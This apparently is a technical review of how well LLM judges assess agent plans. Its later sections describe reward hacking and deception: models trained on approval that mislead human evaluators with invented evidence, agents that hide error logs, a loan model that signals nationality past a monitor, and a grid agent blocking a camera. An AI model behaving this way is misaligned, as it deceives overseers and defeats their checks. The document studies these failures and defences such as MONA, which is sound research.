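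Kaddour and colleagues' three models came close to this second case. Before execution, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When agents looked for bugs, the three models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared predictions were right. Foster and colleagues also gained little by combining three leading models that read the same code.

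Judges of different kinds are more likely to complement each other. Rules tend to reject valid runs, while some model judges accept an agent's false claims. Wan and colleagues compared rules with a model judge on about 1,000 runs, and the two disagreed on 71. People who re-checked those 71 without knowing either verdict agreed with the model more often than with the rules. A developer could therefore ask people to check only the disputed 7% of runs, but this would miss every run on which the model and the rules made the same mistake.

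People and models could divide the work on plans in a similar way. The *OSWorld-Pro* results suggest asking people about feasibility, if they know the environment and have time to check each step. They should give their opinion before seeing the model's. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures how often people agree with a model before and after they read its reasoning. Only the agreement rate from before they read it shows what an independent opinion would add.

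Another approach is to consult a second judge only when the first has low confidence in its verdict. On the difficult questions, Subramanian had pplx-decider pass its least confident 41% of verdicts to Opus 5.5. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 91.5%, compared with 86.7% if it had passed on the same share at random. On a different benchmark, another fast judge's confidence was never low enough to trigger a referral, so its accuracy stayed at 82%, where Opus would have scored 90.5%.

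This method fails if the first judge is equally confident when right and when wrong. Kaddour and colleagues' agents usually gave high estimates to both successful and failed code, so a developer couldn't have used those estimates to decide which work to check again.

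## Whether rubrics, reference plans and evidence-gathering improve the judgement

Adding a second judge doesn't help if both lack the same fact. Developers can instead replace "which is better?" with a list of criteria, show the judge a plan known to work, or let it look things up and try things out before it decides.

### Scoring a plan item by item

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action, divides the evaluation of an agent's run among several LLM judges. One judge scores plan quality, which covers whether the plan splits the goal into as few workable subtasks as possible and picks the best tool for each. Another scores plan adherence, which is whether the agent followed the plan, regardless of the plan's quality. Others cover matters such as tool calls and wasted effort.

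A single score would mix up bad plans with failures to follow good ones. An agent that follows Plan A faithfully until the refund fails to arrive has high adherence, but its plan is bad. Adherence is low when an agent writes Plan B, a good plan, and then skips the fare rules.

The researchers tested the judges on 59 runs by research agents, in which expert annotators had marked 281 errors. Together, the specialised judges found 95% of the errors, while a single judge looking for every kind of error found at most 55%. The specialised judges were also given an example or two from similar runs, so the narrower questions may not explain the whole gain. Only 14 of the 281 errors concerned the quality of the plan. The plan-quality judge found ten of them, but 37% of its flags matched an error that the annotators had traced to the plan.

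The judge also scored plan quality less reliably than adherence. Its scores correlated with a human's at 0.67 for plan quality and 0.92 for adherence, presumably because the record shows both the plan and the actions but may not show whether the plan was sound. When the same judge scored the same runs five times, its plan-quality scores were the least repeatable of the six kinds of score. An automated search for a better prompt removed much of this variation, but it selected prompts only for consistency, so the judge may have become steadier without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made groups of judges agree more with one another, but not with people.

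A four-item rubric for the flight example could cover feasibility, completeness, efficiency and the chance of success. The second column below applies to a judge whose only information is that nine in ten such tickets are refundable.

| Question | Plan A, fare rule unknown | Plan A, fare rule known | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent carry out every step? | Probably | No, there is no refund | Yes |
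| Would the steps meet the whole request? | Yes, if the refund arrives | No, the total is $830 | Yes, for $450 or $540 |
| How much effort and money does it take? | Five steps, $488 on average | Five steps, $830 | Seven steps, $450 or $540 |
| How likely is it to succeed? | 90% | 0% | Close to 100% |

The rubric draws a careful judge's attention to the refund, but it doesn't supply the fare rule. It can also mislead a judge who adds up the marks, because Plan A's brevity could partly make up for its impossible step. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a simple sum treats criteria as independent even when one is a precondition for another. It would be better to give a plan credit for efficiency only if it is feasible. The survey also warns that a rubric permits judges to ignore whatever it leaves out. The rubric above has no criterion for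 departure times, so a plan would lose no marks for booking a 5 a.m. flight.

### Whether separate scores stay separate

A rubric can show what is wrong with a plan only if the judge's opinion of one quality doesn't affect its scores for the others. Psychologists call this influence the halo effect, and have studied it in human raters for about a century. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the usual advice for reducing it and puts each criterion to the judge separately.

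*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this advice on essays. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so a correlation between scores doesn't by itself prove a halo. The study therefore removed the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, then measured the correlation that remained. Across six inexpensive models, the median correlation was 0.31 when a model gave all its scores in one response and 0.16 when it scored each criterion in a separate call. Separate calls roughly halved the halo but didn't remove it. Trained people scoring similar essays showed about as much halo as the models, or more.

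Other studies differ on how much judges merge separate criteria, from almost completely to almost not at all. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four models, all now dated, scored chatbot answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Some of this correlation may reflect the answers themselves, since correct answers are often complete too. The five scores left between 26% and 90% of the variation in the judges' overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge, so those verdicts must have depended partly on noise or on something outside the rubric.

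In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), by contrast, five judges scored business reports with a separate prompt for each criterion, and scores on different criteria were almost uncorrelated. The judges may have been distinguishing between the criteria, but scores that are mostly noise would be uncorrelated too. The closest evidence to agent planning comes from *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), where five criteria applied to 210 attempts seemed to measure only two or three underlying qualities. A developer who scores a plan on four criteria therefore can't assume that each score adds separate information.

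Scoring plan quality in a separate call does not ensure that the score predicts success either. Oota and colleagues did this and found almost no correlation between the two. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalPlan*, found a similar mismatch in plans for programming lessons. On scales from 0 to 1, their planner scored 0.76 for fitting the learner and 0.65 for teaching method, while a rival scored 0.28 and 0.33. Yet with both planners, a learner simulated by a language model ended up with correct code 92% of the time. A smaller version of their planner scored almost as well as the larger one but had the lowest success rate of the nine planners tested, 77%. The scores may reflect something that matters to a real student, but they did not predict whether the simulated one would solve the problem.

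Giving a judge criteria seems to bring its ratings closer to human ratings. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), removing the criteria from a judge's instructions lowered its correlation with human ratings more than removing the reference answer did.

### Showing the judge a plan that works

A judge who doesn't know the fare rule might learn about it from a plan that handles it correctly. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a reference plan helps. Their benchmark contains 4,209 planning problems, and an LLM judge decides whether each plan is correct, grades it and labels its errors. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 720 samples themselves.

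Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them on 92.22% of the samples when it had a reference answer and on 80.83% when it didn't. The published precision and recall imply these numbers of errors:

| Gemini 3 Pro's errors on 720 samples | With a reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a plan that people rejected | 44 | 96 |
| Rejected a plan that people accepted | 12 | 42 |

The reference more than halved both kinds of error, but it didn't make up for a weaker judge. Even with a reference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on only 78.61% of the samples, fewer than Gemini did without one.

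The researchers evidently had the reference plans too, because they noted which correct plans differed from them. Some of the extra agreement between the researchers and the judge may therefore come from both consulting the same references. The researchers also labelled each plan according to what they thought of it, not what happened when an agent carried it out.

A reference plan can also bias a judge against a different plan that would work. Suppose the judge has Plan B as its reference, and another agent proposes to phone the airline and ask for any Thursday seat for less than $220 extra. That plan might succeed, but a judge looking for Plan B's steps would mark it down. The risk is real for agents, since the revised plans of the web agents described earlier looked less like the experts' plans and worked better.

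Sun and colleagues told their judge that the reference was only one possible solution and that departing from it was not in itself an error. They then checked 54 plans that people had accepted even though they differed from the reference. The judge accepted 50 of them (92.6%), so its true acceptance rate for such plans could be anywhere from about 82% to 97%. If these plans were among the 720 samples, the judge rejected four (7%) of the correct plans that departed from the reference and eight (2%) of those that followed it. These numbers are small, but a bias towards the reference would produce this pattern. However, the judge rejected 10% of all correct plans when it had no reference, so the reference probably helped unusual plans too. Developers might reduce the remaining bias by giving the judge the facts behind the reference, such as the fare rule, instead of its steps.

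In a separate experiment, the researchers did carry out plans. Three models wrote plans for 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan using hidden information about the solution, which it was told not to reveal, and the model revised the plan once. Revision improved the results for every model in both environments, but it raised the judge's scores far more. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%. The average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.62 to 0.69, out of a maximum of 1. The difference may be partly because the model had revised its plans to answer the same judge's criticisms.

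### Letting the judge check before deciding

Someone has to solve a task before there can be a reference plan for it. If nobody has, the judge can look for the missing facts itself. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, contrast an ordinary LLM judge, which reads what it is given and returns a verdict, with an Agent-as-a-Judge, which first carries out checks and uses what it finds. In simplified form, the process they describe is a loop:

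$$K_{t+1} = \text{update}(K_t, c_t, r_t), \qquad \text{verdict} = g(K_T)$$

Here *K* is the information the judge has at a given point, *c* is its next check, and *r* is the result its tools return. The judge adds each result to *K*. After the last check, at step *T*, the rule *g* turns *K* into a verdict. The developer can fix the checks in advance or let the judge choose each one after seeing the previous result. A group of judges that only repeats the same overall scoring and takes a vote doesn't fit this description.

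In the flight example, the judge starts with the request and the two plans. It opens the fare rules, learns that there is no refund, and records that Plan A fails at its second step. It then looks up the change fee and the Thursday fares, calculates a total of $540, and chooses Plan B. In all these checks, the judge only reads information. It can't test Plan A by cancelling the real ticket, so it would need a copy of the booking system to go further. Code is easier to test because a judge can run it in isolation. Short trial runs made a large difference in the machine-learning forecasts described earlier.

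You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measure agreement with people's preferences, so a judge may not score higher for finding out whether something works.

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. They studied finished web applications rather than plans, so an agent could operate each one, typically for 30 actions. A judge then considered the record of that session along with the code.

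| What the judge had to determine | Code only | Code and interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two applications a user preferred | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Whether a requirement worked | 77.0% | 81.6% |
| Broken requirements only | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working requirements only | 91.0% | 92.1% |

The first row shows agreement with people, based on 6,858 votes between pairs of applications. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, and adding a single screenshot to the code had already raised its accuracy to 67.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna didn't benefit from the interaction. Ties were removed, so these figures cover only pairs for which a user had a clear preference.

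The other rows come closer to measuring agreement with outcomes. Most of the requirements came from users' complaints about games, for example that the player fell through platforms, and a person verified whether each one worked. The gain from interaction came almost entirely from detecting more faults. The 77.0% and 81.6% figures match simple averages of the judge's accuracy on broken and working requirements. But 323 of the 412 requirements were broken, so the judge was right about roughly 69% of them without interaction and 76% with it. Even after operating the games, it missed 29% of the faults.

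An application can please a user and still be broken, so a developer who wants working software should give more weight to the requirement checks than to the votes. The 92.22% from the *Agent Planning Benchmark* likewise measures agreement with people, even though those people were assessing correctness.

A judge can also make mistakes while checking. Chi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, WebDevJudge, in which an agent that operated web applications judged them less accurately than the best judges that only looked at them. The agent made errors in planning and carrying out its tests.

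### Designing a comparison that can be interpreted

A developer can find out whether a repaired judge predicts success only by comparing its judgements of written plans with what happens when agents carry them out. The judge should answer a separate question about each quality, then estimate the probability that each plan will succeed with a named executor and a stated check on the result. The answers about qualities help to explain errors in the estimates. For example, if the judge gives Plan A a 90% chance of success when the ticket is non-refundable, the error comes from a missing fact if its answers assumed a refund, or from bad reasoning if they correctly recorded that the ticket was non-refundable.

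The judge should see each pair in both orders. Repeating the question in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a biased judge can be consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes two judges in commercial use whose repeatability was above 0.95 but whose position bias was above 0.10. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer should record the result as no preference. The judge should also be able to answer that the plans are equally good or that neither will work, since forcing a choice when it has no preference adds noise to the results.

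The developer should then pick a random subset of the pairs and have agents carry out both plans in each pair. Running only the plans that the judge preferred would never reveal good plans that it had rejected. Each plan needs several runs, because a single result is partly luck, and more than one agent, because a plan may suit one agent and not another. Scoring adherence to the plan separately helps to show whether a failure came from the plan or from an agent that didn't follow it. When comparing the plans' efficiency, the developer should use only successful runs, as the ride-booking study did.

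The same subset can correct the judge's average forecast:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} (y_j - f_j)$$

Here *f* is the judge's forecast for a plan, *N* is the number of plans, *S* is the random subset of *n* plans that agents carried out, and *y* is a plan's actual success rate. The first term is the judge's average forecast, and the second is its average error on the plans in the subset.

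Suppose a judge gives 1,000 plans an average success probability of 70%. The developer runs 100 of them once each. The judge's forecasts for those 100 average 72%, but only 55% succeed. Subtracting this 17-point overestimate from 70% gives a corrected average of 53% for all 1,000 plans. If the differences between forecasts and results have a standard deviation of 0.45, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 62%. The 100 results alone give an interval of 45% to 65%, so this judge adds little. Its forecasts would have to match individual results much more closely to reduce the number of runs needed.

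A developer comparing two planners needs a subset of each planner's plans, because the judge's error may differ between the planners. A judge biased towards long plans, for instance, will overrate a planner that writes them.

The closest test of such a correction used Sunkavalli's essays, with human scores in place of executed plans. On a 1,000-point scale, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 after a correction based on ten human-scored essays, and to 160 with 100 essays. The correction removed each judge's average error but not its mistakes about particular essays. One strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter.

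A correction also stops being valid when the judge changes. A new version of one model scored the same essays 133 points lower than the old version did. Developers can check for such changes with a small test. Having both versions score the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied.

### How many pairs to run

If a judge's true pairwise accuracy is *p*, the number of pairs needed to tell it from guessing is about

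$$n = \left( \frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5} \right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a judge this accurate. For an accuracy of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05, so the ratio is about 28 and its square is about 780 pairs. With its 300 pairs, the Planorama study had only about a 41% chance of detecting a judge who was right 55% of the time.

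This assumes that the label for the better plan is always right. Errors in the label, which were a concern in the Planorama study too, increase the number of pairs needed:

| Judge's true accuracy | Pairs needed if the label is always right | Pairs needed if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 2,200 |
| 60% | 190 | 540 |
| 70% | 47 | 130 |

Seven runs of each plan give labels that are right about 80% of the time if the two plans' true success rates are 80% and 60%. At 14 runs per pair, it would take about 1,800 runs to detect a judge with 70% accuracy and about 31,000 to detect one with 55%. The developer should therefore decide in advance how accurate a judge must be to be worth using. If 55% would be too low to act on, a study large enough to detect it is unnecessary.

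To test a repair, the developer should give the judge the same pairs with and without it. Only the pairs on which the two verdicts differ show which version is better. Suppose the verdicts differ on 20% of pairs and the repair raises accuracy by five percentage points. The repaired judge is right on 62.5% of those differing pairs, and the study needs about 620 pairs in total to detect this gain, even with perfect labels. All these numbers assume that the pairs are independent, so a study that uses the same plan in several pairs needs more pairs.

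## What happens when plans are selected or trained on judgements

When developers use a judge's scores to select plans or train a planner, they also reward plans that the judge overrates. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of plans therefore doesn't show how well it will work for either purpose.

### Picking the highest-scored plan

Suppose an agent writes *n* plans for a task and follows the one that a judge scores highest. If scores and true quality are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score) and have a correlation of *r*, the expected gain over picking a plan at random is

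$$\text{gain} = r \times \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)]$$

in standard deviations of quality. Each *Z* is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the second factor is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average.

| Plans to choose from | Expected maximum | Gain if *r* = 0.18 | Gain if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
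| 100 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.58 | 1.94 |

The 0.18 correlation matches the strongest one between plan scores and success in the ALFWorld study. If the plans' chances of success have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, choosing the judge's top-rated plan out of eight raises the expected chance of success by about 4 points with that judge and 13 with the better one. So a weak judge is still worth using if plans take little effort to generate and the correlation is positive. If the correlation is negative, selection lowers the chance of success, as it would have with the reward models that did worse than chance at picking plans for the Planorama agent.

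Improving the judge can increase the gain more than adding plans to choose from. Going from 8 plans to 1,000 multiplies the gain by 2.3, while raising *r* from 0.18 to 0.6 with the same number of plans multiplies it by 3.3.

The winning plan's score will also overstate its quality. With eight plans and *r* = 0.18, the winner's score is 1.42 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 0.26 above. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form "regressional" and distinguish it from extremal, causal and adversarial forms (cited in Heath, 2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*).

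In the extremal form, the assumption of normality fails. A researcher estimates *r* mostly from ordinary plans, because very high scores are rare, and the relationship may be different at the top. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 among ordinary plans, but one plan in 100 contains a flaw that the judge mistakes for a strength, such as a confident reference to a refund policy that doesn't apply. On average, these plans score three standard deviations higher than the rest, but their quality is one standard deviation lower. The correlation across all plans is still about 0.54, so the flawed plans would barely affect the result of a validation study. Picking the highest-scoring of eight plans still improves quality by about 0.7 standard deviations. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 improves it by only about 0.5, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is no better than a random plan, because it is nearly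 always one of the flawed ones.

Training can produce the same rise and fall. Heath cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which models trained against a reward model at first improved on a more trusted measure, then got worse as training continued.

### Searching with a judge at every step

A planner can also use a judge while writing the plan. In tree search, a model proposes several next steps, a judge scores them, and the search extends the most promising partial plan. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate the judge has to be for this to work. It compared tree search with re-ranking, which scores a few complete plans and picks the best, and with iterative correction, which revises a complete plan over several rounds.

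CodeLlama-13B wrote all the "plans", which were database queries and short Python programs for school maths problems. Because these had right answers, the researchers could check every result and simulate judges of any chosen accuracy by inverting a random share of correct scores. With a judge at 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than the two simpler methods, re-ranking and iterative correction. It overtook them at around 90%. Iterative correction usually needed a perfect judge to do noticeably better than re-ranking.

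Search probably needs a better judge because it relies on the judge more often. If a search makes four choices in a row and can't go back, a judge that is right 80% of the time will get all four right only 41% of the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time, this rises to 66%.

Given one correct and one incorrect query, a real judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, picked the correct one 67% of the time on one set of database questions and 64% on another. Showing it whether each query ran and what it returned raised these figures to 90% and 89%. Even when the judge had this information, tree search and re-ranking had nearly equal success rates, and tree search took about 15 times as long on the set with reported timings.

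With the best judge for the first set of questions, iterative correction failed on 37 questions that re-ranking got right. In 15 of those cases, it had already found the correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that the judge scored higher.

The 90% threshold is a rough guide at best. On the database questions, only a perfect simulated judge gave either method a statistically significant lead over re-ranking, and on the maths problems even a perfect judge didn't. The simulated errors were also random, whereas real judges tend to make the same mistake about similar plans, and a search can encounter that mistake repeatedly.

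Later work suggests that the problem comes partly from judging unfinished solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tried to reduce the damage from judges that misrank partial solutions. One remedy was to choose with some randomness instead of always picking the top-scored option. Another was to let the model finish each partial solution once and have the same judge score the complete version. Accuracy improved most when the search ignored the partial solution's score and used only the finished one's.

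Strong models with a reliable checker may not need elaborate search. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 program-verification tasks by repeatedly revising its work with the proof checker Lean, though it used many tokens. Tree search was of interest mainly for smaller models. Few judges of ordinary plans are as reliable as Lean, which makes no errors about whether a proof is valid.

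### Training a planner on a rubric

Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the planner. The model produces many plans, each gets a reward, and training makes the kinds of plan that earned high rewards more likely. Training can therefore expose weaknesses in a judge that no ordinary plan would have.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model in training received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans using the requirements and seven general guidelines, such as avoiding vague proposals and unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of requirements that a plan met without breaking a guideline.

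In early experiments, plans grew much longer during training because longer plans are more likely to mention each requirement, and LLM judges tend to favour length anyway. The researchers then set a 750-word limit and penalised plans that exceeded it.

They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal.

| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
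|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Proposes sounder experiments | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Has fewer unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

Goel and colleagues call the last quality "feasibility", but their question is closer to what this report calls efficiency. In the experts' judgement, training made plans more complete, but also more complicated and slightly less clear.

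Success here means that experts preferred the plans. The researchers acknowledge that nobody carried the plans out, so the 73.4% is an untested forecast. Experts have a poor record of forecasting research, and the ratings of AI-written ideas fell sharply after other researchers carried out the ideas. The trained model may still write better plans, since the experts strongly preferred them, but the study doesn't show whether the plans are better or only satisfy a careful reader.

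The judge, a frozen copy of the model being trained, began to fail during training. Its grades for the model's plans rose throughout, but after about 120 steps, grades from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. The frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as increasingly wasteful. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect misled the weaker grader, so they used the version of the model from step 100.

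This precaution can't reveal mistakes that both graders make. A panel of three leading models, including Claude, agreed only modestly with the human experts (kappa = 0.30).

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that such training can mislead people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually supplies the reward. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

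| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

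A later replication casts serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it, and a model trained under those conditions could do little except guess and argue well.

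In a repeat of the training with the general reward model, both models were given the full story, and the language model was newer and could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had stayed near 50%. When the missing information was withheld again but the other changes were kept, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing stories therefore only partly explain the original result.

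The replication covers only one of the three cases. It also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it can't show whether people would find the new model's remaining errors more convincing. In the programming task, the code had also shortened about a third of the problems. A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if the shortened problems explained most of the programming result.

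That version also includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting long texts is common in training and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real evaluators, who have no time to check long sources. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither limit, so readers could not have known about them. But many plan judges are in the same position as those evaluators, and approve a refund step without having read the fare rules. Together, the two studies suggest that giving the judge the facts can determine whether a model learns to be right or persuasive.

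There is also evidence of the general danger outside this experiment. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it responded with admiration to a user who said they felt like a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has caused real products to mislead people. They dispute only whether the 2024 study shows that ordinary training has this effect.

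### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Training then maximises how good runs look to the evaluator, which can differ from how good they are. The paper proves that if this training produces a suboptimal policy (rule for choosing actions), the agent will exaggerate its performance, give up some real performance to make a good impression, or both.

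One of their examples is an agent that installs software. The numbers here are invented. An installation succeeds 80% of the time, and a success earns 10 points. A failure with a visible error loses 5 points. If the agent hides the error message, a failure leaves the log blank and loses 6 points, because the user has more trouble fixing it. The log would also be blank if the agent had never tried, which scores 0.

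If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a blank log hides a failure, they value the log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, which is better than the −5 for a visible error message. Hiding errors therefore wins approval unless the evaluator puts that chance at 83% or higher.

A suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installer normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so a blank log means either success or no attempt, and the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely. The agent can print a long report that proves success, but the user loses 1 point by reading it.

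| Situation | What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log announces success | Shows errors | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Log announces success | Hides errors | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Success leaves log blank | Keeps log brief | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Success leaves log blank | Prints long report | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Success leaves log blank | Doesn't install | 0 | 5.0 |

In both situations, training would teach the agent a suboptimal policy. Trusting blank logs more wouldn't fix the second situation, because if the evaluator treated a blank log as more than 62% likely to mean success, the agent would do best by not installing the package at all.

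Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, which means raising the evaluator's overestimates in order to look better. The second is overjustification, which means paying a real cost to reduce their underestimates. The proof is short. Let *J* be a policy's true average value, *J*_obs its average value to the evaluator, and *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then

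$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

If training settles on a policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse, the left-hand side must be larger for the trained policy than for the best one. So the trained policy has either a higher *E*⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower *E*⁻, which is overjustification.

The result assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator whose beliefs don't adapt to the agent. If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, their average valuation would be correct. Real evaluators can learn some of an agent's tricks, but training may produce new ones faster. Training that accounted for what the evaluator couldn't see produced the best policy in three of four small tests. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were compatible with more than one set of goals, so the agent still hid its errors.

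The same incentives apply to written plans. A planner trained on approval could leave out the condition that might make Plan A fail, or add checks to Plan B that reassure the reader but accomplish nothing.

### The case for approval in advance

All this seems to favour training on outcomes, because an agent rewarded only when the traveller has a valid Thursday ticket gains nothing from a persuasive plan alone. But outcome checks also have weaknesses, which an agent trained on outcomes can learn to exploit in ways nobody foresaw.

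Suppose an agent passes a check if a reservation for a Thursday flight exists and total spending is below $600. The agent might discover that the airline offers free 24-hour holds, place one, and never pay. It would pass the check, but the reservation would lapse the next day. Anyone asked beforehand would have said that stopping without paying wouldn't help the traveller fly on Thursday.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to train agents on such advance judgements. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards it only for its immediate result *r* and for an overseer's approval *A*, an estimate of how much the action will help later:

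$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} r_k\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

The overseer gives *A* without seeing what the action led to. If a trick takes several steps to work, its early steps get no reward unless the overseer thinks they are good ideas. The overseer doesn't have to detect the trick, or even know that it exists.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An LLM judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

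In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. Nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

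The last setting was a grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole, but could earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the neural-network version, Heath reports that ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of runs. With MONA, the agent never blocked the camera, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

These settings were built to include an incentive for a trick, so the results show that MONA can remove such an incentive, but not how often ordinary training goes wrong. The protection also depends on approval not being based on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision a frozen copy of the model later made, the hidden signalling returned.

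That finding complicates the earlier argument for using forecasters trained on past results. Such a forecaster might approve the unpaid hold because similar bookings passed the check before. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about prediction markets, where traders could correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it came from a trick.

### What approval costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. The overseer's ignorance also leads to mistakes in ordinary tasks. An overseer who doesn't know the fare rule will approve of cancelling the ticket in Plan A, and a MONA agent will go on cancelling tickets however many refunds fail to arrive, whereas an agent trained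 on outcomes would soon stop.

How much performance the agent loses depends on the overseer. With perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy, and if approval reflects how an expert would continue from each point, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Practical overseers will be less reliable. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with models trained to recognise intended and unintended behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so most of the shortfall may come from too little training. The absence of camera-blocking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has learned very little is unlikely to have learned to block the camera.

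MONA also does not stop the overseer from wrongly approving an individual action. The agent still has an incentive to make each step sound good to the overseer, so every weakness of plan judges described so far applies to MONA's approval signal.

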